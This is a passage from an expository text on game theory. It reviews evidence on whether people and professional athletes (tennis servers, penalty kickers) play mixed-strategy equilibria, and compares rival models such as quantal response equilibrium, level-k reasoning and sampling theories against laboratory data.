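Zollman's objection that anyone who prefers a mixture will want to toss again once the coin has landed applies to the ambiguity-averse Row. Row's worst case is 0.9 before the draw, but falls to 0.8 if the draw selects Down and to 0.45 if it selects Up. After drawing Up, a Row who cannot draw again would rather switch to Down. A Row who makes this switch always plays Down, and a Column who expects that always plays Left.

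The Row who overrates long shots has the opposite temptation. In the table, this Row values the mixture at 1.39, Up at 1.09 and Down at 0.99, and so wants to switch to Up whenever the draw selects Down. The preference that gives a player a reason to randomise therefore also gives a reason to ignore the result. A player who maximises ordinary expected payoff avoids this problem by mixing only between equally good actions, and so has no reason to switch after the draw.

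People can avoid the temptation to overrule a random draw by letting someone else or a computer make it and act on the result. Agranov and Ortoleva's students did this when they paid for the coin toss, since the computer carried out the result and told them what they had earned only at the end. Their choices show that some people will pay for a random decision, but not that they would obey a coin they could overrule. A card player who tosses a coin mentally, or a captain who rolls dice in private, can overrule the result.

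Regret may work differently if it comes from responsibility. A person who tosses a coin to avoid blame succeeds only by following the result, since overruling it would make the choice their own again. Responsibility aversion may therefore give a player a reason to obey the coin, but it does not determine what the odds should be.

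## Do professional athletes play mixed equilibria?

Professional athletes should be more likely than laboratory subjects to play a mixed equilibrium, because they practise one game for years, compete for large prizes, and face opponents who look for habits to exploit. Researchers have tested the theory on tennis serves and football penalties, where two players with opposed interests choose from a few options at almost the same moment.

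Each point in tennis begins when the server hits the ball into a marked box across the net, and the receiver tries to return it. In men's professional tennis the serve bounces less than half a second after the server hits it, so the receiver has to favour one side before seeing where the ball will go. Watching the server's body helps little, because professionals learn to use the same motion for every direction, according to *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine Learning* (2026).

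### What equal win rates test

Walker and Wooders model a point as a game in which the server serves left or right and the receiver favours left or right. The table gives the server's chance of winning the point. The numbers are invented, but they produce averages close to real ones.

| | Receiver favours left | Receiver favours right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

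If the receiver favours left with probability r, the server wins with probability 0.79 − 0.21r by serving left and 0.49 + 0.24r by serving right. Both equal 0.65 when r is 2/3. In equilibrium the server serves left with probability 8/15.

Researchers cannot fill in this table for a real match, because they see only the direction of the serve and who won the point, not which side the receiver favoured. They therefore cannot calculate how often the server should serve left, but they can check whether serves to the two sides win equally often. This tests the receiver's mixing, just as Row's average payoffs from Up and Down test Column's mixing in the 9-to-1 game. If the receiver favoured each side half the time, left serves would win 68.5 per cent of points and right serves only 61 per cent.

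Researchers can test whether servers play the equilibrium by looking at the order of their serves. In 2011 Walker, Wooders and Rabah Amir proved that players in equilibrium should treat each point as if it were the only one. Their proof assumes that winning a point improves a player's prospects, and that the chances in the table do not depend on what happened earlier. Each serve's direction should then be independent of the directions of previous serves. The server alternates between the right and left halves of the court, and the probabilities may differ between the two.

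### Ten famous matches

Walker and Wooders studied videotapes of ten long tennis matches between leading men, played from 1974 to 1997. They divided each match into four samples, according to who was serving and from which half of the court. The 40 samples contained 3,026 first serves to the left or right. Servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. The two win rates differed significantly in one sample, whereas about two such differences would be expected by chance.

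A single sample of about 75 serves reveals little. In a 1974 Wimbledon match against Stan Smith, Ken Rosewall served left on 70 of 75 points from one half of the court, so his win rate on the right rests on five serves. Depoorter, Jantschgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax Under Pressure* that the left and right win rates differed by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 samples. The samples are more informative together. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver in their example had favoured each side half the time, their joint test would have rejected equal win rates 58 per cent of the time. The test would usually have missed smaller errors. Choosing long matches may also have favoured the theory, since a match can run long because both players are close to equilibrium.

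However, the servers switched sides too often for their choices to be independent, and a joint test clearly rejected random play. Professionals therefore share this habit with O'Neill's subjects, but in a milder form.

### Half a million serves

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. Gauriot and colleagues used its records of 3,172 matches from 2005 to 2009, which gave them 465,262 usable serves.

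Such a large collection required a new statistical test. The test Walker and Wooders used relies on an approximation that works well for long samples, but its small errors add up over thousands of short ones. In simulations with 7,000 samples, it nearly always rejected equal win rates even when they were equal. Gauriot and colleagues used exact probabilities instead. These change in uneven steps because the number of points won is always a whole number. Their test smooths the steps with a random draw, so its result varies slightly each time. They ran it 10,000 times on the same serves and counted how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level.

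| | First serves | Second serves |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.01% of runs | 2.58% of runs |
| Women | 44.73% of runs | 16.01% of runs |

The men's results closely match the theory. From the right half of the court, their first serves won 65.0 per cent of points when they went left and 64.7 per cent when they went right. The women's figures were 57.9 and 56.6 per cent, a small gap that might still lose a receiver some points over a career.

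Low statistical power cannot easily explain the men's result. In a simulation with 7,000 samples of 30 serves, receivers in the example favoured left 65 per cent of the time instead of 66.7. Left serves then won less than one percentage point more often than right serves, and the test detected the difference 85 per cent of the time. However, every simulated receiver made the same mistake, and errors that differed from match to match would be harder to detect.

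Gauriot and colleagues then divided the receivers by world ranking. Among women, serves to the two sides won equally often against receivers in the better-ranked half but not against the others. Among men, they won equally often against both groups. The researchers suggest that men's tennis weeds out poor receivers more strictly because the serve matters more there. Men win 64 per cent of points on their own serve and women 58 per cent, and men hit about twice as many aces (serves the receiver cannot touch). A woman with a weaker return can make up for it in longer rallies. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

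Successive first serves remained negatively correlated for both sexes, with an average correlation of −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For a server who uses both sides equally, these figures mean repeating the last direction about 46 and 42 per cent of the time. Part of this correlation is an artefact, since even random sequences of 30 serves have an average correlation of about −0.03. Better-ranked men switched direction less excessively, but ranking made no clear difference among women.

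The men's habit could persist for years because an opponent could gain only a little from it. In Walker and Wooders's example, a receiver who knew of a correlation of −0.086 and always favoured the likelier side would reduce the server's share of points won from 65 to about 64 per cent.

### From points to games

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached a very different conclusion by studying whole service games. One player serves throughout a game and needs at least four points, and at least two more than the receiver, to win it.

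A small advantage on each point becomes a larger one over a game. Suppose the server wins each point independently with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. The server can win the game without losing a point, after losing one or two, or after the players reach three points each. Adding these possibilities gives

p⁴ + 4p⁴q + 10p⁴q² + 20p³q³ × p²/(p² + q²).

A tennis server with a 50 per cent chance of winning each point wins half their games. If that chance rises to 55 per cent, the server wins about 9.2 per cent of games to love, 16.5 per cent to 15, 18.5 per cent to 30 and 18.2 per cent after deuce, for a total of 62.3 per cent. Differences too small to detect in single points may therefore be visible in games.

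Anderson and colleagues used the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches shot by shot. They focused on ten pairings among six former world number ones, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They included three serve directions, since players also serve straight at the receiver's body. They also let the result of a serve depend on recent serves, an effect they call muscle memory. A server may find it easier to repeat a serve, and a receiver may return a serve better after just seeing a similar one.

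For each pairing, they estimated the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance that the server then wins the point. They used these estimates to calculate the best direction at every score and after every recent pattern of serves, working backwards from the end of the game. In a mixed equilibrium, every direction should give the same chance of winning the game in every situation, so the calculated serves should do no better than any other sequence until the receiver notices a change.

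Instead, the calculated strategy won more games than the players did in all ten pairings. The last column of the table below converts the results into points, assuming for simplicity that the server has the same chance of winning every point.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Games won with calculated strategy | Equivalent share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | from 59% to 71% |
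| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 94% | from 65% to 74% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | from 59% to 68% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 88% | from 64% to 68% |

It is hard to believe that Nadal could sustain the rise from 71 to 91.5 per cent in the researchers' figures. It would be like winning 12 more points in every hundred against one of the best receivers in history, which would take him from below the average for male professionals to well above it. Magnification accounts for less than half of that gain, so the calculation must also have found large advantages on individual points.

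The calculation holds the receiver's behaviour fixed, along with the speed and spin of the serves. Anderson and colleagues accept that a receiver would eventually notice the new pattern and adjust, and they do not advise players to adopt it. The test is still valid, because in equilibrium a player could not gain by changing strategy even if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. But the 91.5 per cent figure does not predict what would happen if a player adopted the pattern.

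Estimation error is a more serious worry. Suppose three directions all win 65 per cent of points, and a researcher estimates each win rate from 50 serves. The direction that looks best will on average look about six percentage points better than it is, so a strategy that always chooses it appears to gain even when no gain exists. Anderson and colleagues knew of this problem and tested their strategy against 500 sets of chances drawn at random around their estimates. The test shows that the strategy can tolerate some error, but it does not seem to remove the bias, because the draws are centred on the same inflated estimates. A better check would be to calculate the strategy from some matches and test it on others.

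### When switching sides fits the equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues show that excessive switching can be consistent with equilibrium if earlier serves affect later ones. Researchers had usually treated such switching as a departure from equilibrium.

Suppose that receivers who have just faced a left serve return another one better when they favour that side. Say this lowers the server's chance of winning such a point, in Walker and Wooders's table, from 0.58 to 0.54. If we ignore any effect on later points, the server's equilibrium frequency of left serves drops from 53 to 49 per cent. The receiver favours left 61 per cent of the time instead of 67, and both directions win about 64 per cent of points. In this case, equilibrium play means serving left slightly less often after a left serve.

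Not every carry-over has this effect. If a left serve became better when repeated, raising both numbers in the top row by 0.02, the server would still serve left 53 per cent of the time. The receiver would adjust instead, as the other player does in the 9-to-1 game, and would favour left 71 per cent of the time.

Serial correlation alone therefore does not show that a server has failed to play the equilibrium. The theory still requires equal win rates, but they must be equal after each recent pattern of serves.

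### Why the tennis studies disagree

Gauriot and colleagues asked whether serves to the left and right win equally often within a match, and Anderson and colleagues asked whether they do so after each recent pattern of serves. Left and right serves can win equally often over a whole match without doing so after every pattern.

The receiver in the example might favour left three-quarters of the time or seven-twelfths of the time, depending on the previous serve, with each situation equally common. In the first situation, right serves win 67 per cent of points and left serves 63. In the second, left serves win 67 per cent and right serves 63. If the server uses the same mixture in both situations, each direction wins 65 per cent overall. A test that ignores the previous serve would therefore find no difference between the directions, even though a server who knew the pattern could win nearly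 67 per cent of points.

The tests in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* fit this possibility. They rejected equal win rates on points for nine of the ten pairings when they allowed for muscle memory, but for only two when they did not. Having three directions and more serves per pairing made little difference by itself.

This explanation has a weakness, however. Recent serves clearly influenced where players served next in nine of the ten pairings, but they detectably affected whether players won the point in only two, and the evidence in both was barely significant. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers shift their positions and so cancel the effect. But if recent serves hardly affect who wins the point, it is odd that allowing for them reveals such large differences in win rates. Some of those differences may come from fitting a detailed model to limited data. Anderson and colleagues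 distrusted their most sweeping test of whole games because its statistics grew quickly with the number of conditions tested. A more cautious version, which checked six scores, rejected equality for six of the ten pairings.

Anderson and colleagues think the players' mistake lies in their beliefs. The serves they observed would be nearly optimal for players who misjudged their own strengths and their opponents'. They also argue that professionals would not pay for statistical advice if they already played perfectly. That is reasonable, although a player might also need advice to keep up with opponents who keep changing. They suggest a field experiment in which players try the calculated strategies in real matches, which would settle much of the disagreement.

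### Pressure and the pleasure of a long rally

Depoorter and colleagues looked for departures from equilibrium at the most important moments. They took the ten players with the most aces per match from 2010 to 2015 and separated ordinary points from pressure points. Pressure points include those on which the server could lose the game, those that could lead to such a point, and all points in a tie-break, which decides a set when the players are level.

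If each point is a separate game, players should win equally often on pressure points and ordinary points, and mix their serve directions in the same proportions on both. A combined test rejected these predictions at the 1 per cent level for the ten players together, and at the 5 per cent level for six individually. When pressure and ordinary points were pooled, the same tests found little evidence against equilibrium play. Eight of the ten players tended to save their better serves for pressure points. For example, John Isner's strongest serve from the left half of the court went wide, but on ordinary points he more often served down the middle.

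Depoorter and colleagues do not call this irrational, because a serve may become less effective as the receiver gets used to it, so a player might sensibly save it. The points would then not be separate games, and a more complicated equilibrium might fit the players' behaviour. But saving a serve can also make it predictable. In the 1980 Wimbledon final against Bjorn Borg, John McEnroe served down the middle from the left half about half the time overall, but only a fifth of the time when losing the point would have cost him the game. *Minimax Under Pressure* recounts that by the end of the tie-break, Borg was moving across before McEnroe served.

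To collect enough pressure points, Depoorter and colleagues combined matches against similarly ranked, right-handed receivers with two-handed backhands. These receivers may still not be similar enough. Nadal sent 66 per cent of his first serves to Federer's left but only 40 per cent to Djokovic's, according to Anderson and colleagues. Servers also face more pressure points against better receivers. If a server uses different mixtures against stronger and weaker receivers, the combined records will show a change under pressure even if the server's mixture against each receiver stays the same.

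Researchers have also asked whether players care only about winning the point. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, examined how much risk players take with their serves. A safer serve lands in more often but leads to more rallies. He estimates that 119 of 151 professionals put extra value on winning through a rally, and that this makes their second serves too cautious. Without this preference, a typical player would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their service points and 2.4 percentage points more of their matches, and could expect about $33,000 more in prize money at the 2025 US Open.

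Dupuy infers the preference from the serves by assuming that players choose perfectly given what they want. A player who misjudged the risks could produce the same serves. But if the preference is real, equilibrium no longer requires exactly equal win rates. A server who enjoys rallies would be indifferent between two directions when the one that leads to more rallies wins slightly fewer points.

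All these studies of matches have to infer the server's choice from where the ball landed. If a serve aimed at the edge of the box drifts towards the receiver's body, it is recorded as a body serve. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem, in which members of Brigham Young University's men's team served at known targets.

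### Penalty kicks and the problem of pooling

In a football penalty, one player shoots from a fixed spot and only the goalkeeper may try to stop the ball. The kicker chooses left, centre or right, and the goalkeeper chooses to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre. This closely approximates a simultaneous game, but each kicker takes few penalties and seldom meets the same goalkeeper twice.

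Gauriot and colleagues summarise the two best-known studies. In 2002 Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose examined all 459 penalties taken over three years in the top French and Italian leagues. They worked out which of the theory's predictions would still hold if researchers combined penalties by different players, and the data agreed with those predictions. For example, kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 penalties involving 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers, each with at least 30 penalties. He rejected equal scoring rates at the 5 per cent level for only two of the kickers.

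Pooling data from several players can mislead because players differ in skill. Suppose Anna scores 90 per cent of her penalties on either side and shoots left four times in five, while Beth scores 70 per cent on either side and shoots left one time in five. Each player scores equally often on both sides, as the theory requires. But if they take the same number of penalties, their pooled scoring rate is 86 per cent on the left and only 74 on the right. Pooling can also hide a real difference. If one kicker scores more often on the left and another scores more often on the right by the same amount, the pooled rates can be equal although both kickers are making a mistake.

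Chiappori and his colleagues found evidence that scoring chances vary with the kicker but not with the goalkeeper. This would justify treating goalkeepers as identical and pooling one kicker's penalties against them. Palacios-Huerta pooled penalties against different goalkeepers, and Gauriot and colleagues criticise him for ignoring the differences between them. Palacios-Huerta also merged shots to the centre with shots to the kicker's natural side, which reduced the game to two choices.

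Studying kickers separately avoids the problem that Anna and Beth illustrate, but leaves little data for each one. If a kicker took 15 penalties on each side and truly scored 85 per cent on the left and 70 per cent on the right, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this large difference only about one time in six. Chiappori and his colleagues tested the 27 kickers who had taken at least five penalties, and rejected equal scoring rates at the 10 per cent level for five of them, when chance alone would produce about three rejections.

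Depoorter and colleagues observe that Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose said only that they could not reject the theory, although later writers often cite their work as positive support. The difference matters because tests this weak can fail to reject a false theory. Kovash and Levitt raised the general problem of low statistical power in 2009, and Gauriot and colleagues presented their data on half a million serves partly as an answer to it.

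Evidence from other sports is less favourable to equilibrium. In baseball, pitchers vary the speed and path of the ball to deceive the batter, but some kinds of pitch earn significantly better results than others, according to work by Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard that Anderson and colleagues cite. Anderson and colleagues also cite David Romer's 2006 finding that American football teams make poor decisions on fourth down, the last of their four attempts to advance the ball ten yards. This shows that rich and motivated teams can make serious mistakes, but it is weak evidence about mixing because Romer analysed which option was better, not whether teams were unpredictable. In basketball, a study of shots at the end of NBA games found systematic departures from equilibrium when the stakes were highest, according to the University of Zurich's *New Research by Heinrich Nax Challenges a Classic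 Theory*.

### Athletes in the laboratory

If athletes have a general skill at playing mixed equilibria, they should be able to use it in an unfamiliar game. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played according to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. The result suggested that earlier laboratory tests had failed to find equilibrium play because they used the wrong subjects.

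Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate Palacios-Huerta and Volij's finding with their own sample of professionals, and Wooders argued in 2010 that the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues, who describe this exchange, also mention a related experiment with expert chess players. Although these players should have been good at reasoning backwards from the end of a game, they played the centipede game much as students do.

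The evidence for a general skill is therefore poor, and the tennis results can be explained without one. Walker and Wooders suggested that a player's sense of the right mixture may be only subconscious, and that good opponents quickly punish large errors. A receiver who has faced thousands of serves may have learned to cover the two sides in roughly the right proportions without comparing probabilities, and players who never learned this may not have reached the top level. This is close to Nash's mass action, in which people reach equilibrium frequencies by learning what works. Learning this way on the pitch would not teach a footballer how often to play a Joker in a card game.

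## Which models predict play better than mixed equilibrium?

People in laboratory games depart from mixed equilibrium in regular ways, such as the own-payoff effect. Economists have tried to predict these departures by modelling people's mistakes, their limited reasoning about one another, and how they learn.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, the most widely used rival to mixed equilibrium, is based on an idea from psychology. When people were asked which of two lights was brighter, their answers were fairly reliable if the difference was large and more random if it was small. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied this idea to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their model, players sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones, and everyone correctly expects everyone else's mistakes.

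In the usual logit version, a player with two actions whose expected payoffs are u₁ and u₂ chooses the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(u₁ − u₂))).

The number λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0, the player chooses each action half the time regardless of the payoffs. At a very high λ, the player almost always chooses the better action. As λ increases and mistakes vanish, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

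In the 9-to-1 game, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up pays Row 10q − 1 more than Down, and Left pays Column 1 − 2p more than Right. At precision 1 the equilibrium must therefore satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 10q))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(2p − 1)).

The solution is p = 0.89 and q = 0.31.

| Precision | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
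| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Row plays Up more than half the time at every precision between the extremes, but splits evenly if the prize of 9 falls to 1, which is known as the own-payoff effect. In the mixed equilibrium, Column plays Left so rarely that Up loses its advantage. When Column makes mistakes, Left is played more often than that, so Up remains the better action and Row usually chooses it.

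The logit formula also describes players who make no mistakes. Suppose each player has a private bonus for each action, drawn independently from an extreme value distribution, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, bonus included. To others, who can't see the bonuses, the player's choices will follow the logit formula. Harsanyi's purification also uses private bonuses, but it shrinks them to zero to recover the mixed equilibrium, whereas quantal response equilibrium keeps them at whatever size fits the data.

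Bonuses of that size can be hard to believe. At precision 1, the difference between Row's two bonuses has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is twice Row's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium. Mistakes seem to explain noise this large better than tastes do. Players don't randomise on purpose under either explanation, because those with bonuses make definite choices and those who make mistakes choose partly at random without meaning to.

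### Can quantal response equilibrium be wrong?

McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition specifies nothing about the distribution of the private disturbances except that its average is zero. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) that the model can therefore fit any pattern of play in which every action has some chance of being chosen. The result still holds if the disturbances are required either to be independent across actions or to have the same distribution for every action, but not both.

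Suppose Row players choose Up 90 per cent of the time and Column players choose Left 5 per cent of the time. Up is then worth 0.45 and Down 0.95, so most Row players are choosing the worse action. But if Up also carries a random private disturbance, a bonus of 1 nine times in ten and a penalty of 9 one time in ten, the disturbance averages zero and Row players prefer Up exactly 90 per cent of the time. A good fit to one game is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the researcher restricted the disturbances beforehand. Haile and colleagues present this as a problem for testing the model, not as a reason to reject the idea.

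Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that applied work nearly always assumes independent and identically distributed disturbances. A player must then choose the better of two actions at least half the time. In the 9-to-1 game, if Row played Up less than half the time, Column would play Left at least half the time. Up would then be much better for Row, so Row must play Up at least half the time. Column therefore plays Left at most half the time, but at least a tenth of the time, because otherwise Down would be better for Row. These limits contain only a fifth of the possible combinations and exclude the pattern of 90 and 5 per cent. The choices in both of Goeree and Holt's lopsided games fall inside the corresponding limits.

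Some economists now treat limits of this kind as the prediction. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, generalises quantal response equilibrium so that it predicts a set of outcomes and needs no particular formula for the noise. M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2021, also relaxes the assumption that beliefs are correct. It assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that their beliefs rank the actions in the right order. In the 9-to-1 game it sets the same limits on play, and Row may hold any belief that gives Left a probability above one in ten. It does not depend on why choices vary, so it is compatible with individuals who randomise and with individuals who differ from one another.

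The logit version with a single precision makes sharper predictions, and they sometimes fail. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that one precision could not fit both players in their games, and proposed a separate one for each. Goeree and Holt's $3.20 game shows signs of the same problem. With payoffs measured in units of 40 cents, the Rows' choices imply a precision of about 11 and the Columns' about 1.8. No shared precision predicts that more than about 85 per cent of Rows will choose Top, but 96 per cent did. With only 25 Rows, the gap could still be luck, since at a rate of 85 per cent, 24 or more would choose Top about one time in eleven.

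Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let precision vary between people. A limiting case of their model is one in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

### People who think a step ahead

Level-k models assume that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player chooses without any strategy, often at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 thinks they are exactly one step ahead of the other.

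| Level | Row plays | Column plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | either (indifferent) |
| 2 | Up | Right |
| 3 | Down | Right |
| 4 | Down | Left |

This table assumes that level-0 players in the 9-to-1 game choose each action half the time. If a third of people are at level 1, half at level 2 and a sixth at level 3, and the indifferent Columns split evenly, then 83 per cent of Rows play Up and 17 per cent of Columns play Left. Goeree and Holt found 96 and 16 per cent in a similar game that people played only once.

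The frequencies come from the mixture of people. Apart from the indifferent Columns, each person makes a definite choice and would repeat it unless their view of the opponent changed. Most of them are also wrong about the opponent, which is possible only while they have had little chance to learn, so economists use level-k mainly for first encounters with a game.

The predictions depend on what level 0 does, which is hard to settle when the actions have names. *Fatal attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) studied hide-and-seek games, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider and the hider wins otherwise. In equilibrium each place is equally likely, whatever its label. One of the experiments it re-examined used four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. Hiders and seekers both chose the third box most often, which made the hiders easier to find, and seekers chose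 it more often than hiders did.

Crawford and Iriberri's explanation is that level-0 players are drawn to the conspicuous boxes, the B and the two at the ends. Level-1 hiders avoid those and hide in the third box, and level-2 seekers expect this and look there.

This explanation rests on an assumption about what people find conspicuous. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured conspicuousness in four experiments, and the model did not explain behaviour with any of the measurements. Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied to a 2014 objection that the model did not carry over to other games with labels. Wolff's result is more damaging than that objection because Wolff tested the assumption itself.

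### Learning from one's own winnings

People who play a game repeatedly can choose their actions without any theory of how the opponent will behave. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth showed in 1998 that a simple reinforcement model predicted play better than equilibrium did across a dozen repeated games with only mixed equilibria. In the model, each action has a weight that increases by the amount the player wins when using it, and the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight.

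Suppose Row's two actions in the 9-to-1 game each start with a weight of 5. One win with Up raises its weight to 14, and Row then plays Up 74 per cent of the time. Down would need nine wins to catch up. This produces the own-payoff effect even if the player doesn't know the payoff table.

Individuals in this model choose at random, but they do not choose the odds, which depend on past winnings and change from round to round. Their choices therefore depend on what happened earlier, as they did for many of O'Neill's subjects.

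### Twelve games in Bonn

Learning models usually need computer simulation, and small details can change the result, so *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compares theories that predict long-run frequencies directly. In the experiment, 864 students at the University of Bonn played twelve two-by-two games whose only equilibrium was mixed. Each student played one game for 200 rounds against changing opponents, and saw the opponent's choice after each round. In six of the games the players' payoffs always had the same sum, so one player could gain only at the other's expense.

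Besides mixed equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium, they tested three theories:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven of the other side's past choices and gives the best reply to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls six past results of each action and takes the action with the higher total.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player feels a pull towards the other action whenever it would have paid more, in proportion to the amount missed. Long-run frequencies are those at which the pulls in both directions are equal. The theory counts a loss double, where a loss means getting less than one could have guaranteed with a pure strategy.

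Impulse balance is easy to solve in the 9-to-1 game, where no payoff counts as a loss. Row forgoes 1 by playing Up against Right and 9 by playing Down against Left, so balance requires p(1 − q) = 9(1 − p)q. Column forgoes 1 by playing Left against Up or Right against Down, so pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to q = 1 − p. Row therefore plays Up with probability p = 3/4, and Column plays Left with probability q = 1/4.

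| Prediction for the 9-to-1 game | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Action sampling | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Impulse balance | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Quantal response, precision 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

All four rivals predict an own-payoff effect. The two sampling theories come closest to the 63 per cent that Ochs found in a similar game, but none of the four fits the Tsinghua students who divided evenly between Top and Bottom. Under the sampling theories, a player has a definite best reply to nearly every sample, and the only randomness is in what the player happens to recall. Selten and Chmura aim only to predict the frequencies, and do not assume that any student kept to one mixture for 200 rounds or that students in the same role behaved alike.

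Mixed equilibrium predicted play well in some of these games. In the table, games 1 and 7 have the same equilibrium, and so do games 6 and 12. Games 1 and 6 are constant-sum games.

| Game | Up, equilibrium | Up, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 90.9% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 9.1% | 14.1% | 90.9% | 56.4% |
| 6 | 45.5% | 44.5% | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| 12 | 45.5% | 43.9% | 63.6% | 60.4% |

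Mixed equilibrium comes within about four points of observed play in games 6 and 12, where it predicts a fairly even split, but every theory in the comparison does well there. In games 1 and 7 it misses the frequency of Left by 22 and 35 points. An earlier study by Ken Binmore and two colleagues argued that mixed equilibrium works reasonably well in two-by-two games with a constant sum. Selten and Chmura answer that nobody can judge a theory's fit without comparing it with that of other theories.

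Game 7 is also hard to explain with quantal response equilibrium. Given how often the Rows played Up, the Columns would have earned slightly more on average from Right, yet they chose Left more than half the time. The model cannot produce this pattern if its disturbances are independent and identically distributed, although an average over several groups may hide differences between them.

Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first and quantal response equilibrium fourth, ahead only of mixed equilibrium. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2011) corrected computational errors in their analysis and found that mixed equilibrium was clearly the worst and the other four models were about equally good. It also reanalysed older experiments, where the other three alternatives to mixed equilibrium beat impulse balance once they too gave extra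 weight to losses.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but rejected the conclusion that the models performed equally well. In their tests, the two sampling theories still predicted play better than quantal response equilibrium over all twelve games. They doubted that giving losses extra weight improves predictions in general, because it had helped in the older experiments but made the sampling theories less accurate in the Bonn data.

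Their stronger complaint is about parameters. Estimates of the precision parameter, λ, ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets that Brunner and his colleagues examined, and estimates of the action sample size ranged from 1 to 12. Precision also depends on the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A researcher who can set the parameter only after seeing the data has described play without predicting it. Mixed equilibrium and impulse balance need no such parameter, but of the two, only impulse balance was accurate in these games.

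### One choice in each of 2,416 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a much larger scale. The researchers generated 1,208 two-by-two games by computer and treated each player's side as a separate case, which gave 2,416 cases. Through an online platform, 4,673 Americans each made choices in 20 of these cases, against a new opponent each time and without learning the results, for a total of 93,460 choices.

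Researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, the share of people choosing each action, and used its accuracy as the ceiling. A model's "completeness" is how much of the gap in accuracy between random guessing and that ceiling the model closes, on games the researchers had not used to fit it.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
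| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| Neural network | 100% |

Noise accounts for most of the improvement. Among the simpler models in the preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), level-1 reasoning with logit noise reaches 77.5 per cent, and quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that everyone's beliefs are correct, reaches 76.5. Level-2 reasoning and quantal response equilibrium both reach 86 per cent when risk aversion and separate beliefs about noise are added. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether people reason one or two steps ahead or are in equilibrium but make mistakes.

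The gain from 86 to 96 per cent comes from letting the amount of noise depend on the game. People's choices follow the payoffs less closely in games that are harder to work out. The researchers built an index of difficulty from features such as the number of steps of reasoning a game requires. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored high on the index and were less sure that they had chosen well.

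Each person saw a game only once, so we cannot tell from the shares whether anyone randomised. The stakes were also tiny, since only one game counted for payment and could earn at most 50 cents. The 22 per cent is only weak evidence about mixed equilibrium in particular, because Zhu and colleagues excluded games whose only equilibria require mixing, such as matching pennies and the 9-to-1 game. The idea that people randomise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why the Nash predictions failed.

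## Why are models with only pure strategies still used?

Zhu and colleagues left out games whose only equilibria require mixing, and economists often make a similar choice when building models. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, reports that many modellers use only pure equilibria in games that have them, because mixed strategies are less intuitive. Greinecker and Podczeck describe the same preference among applied game theorists. Both works point to the indifference objection, which does not apply to strict equilibria.

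### A market with room for one firm

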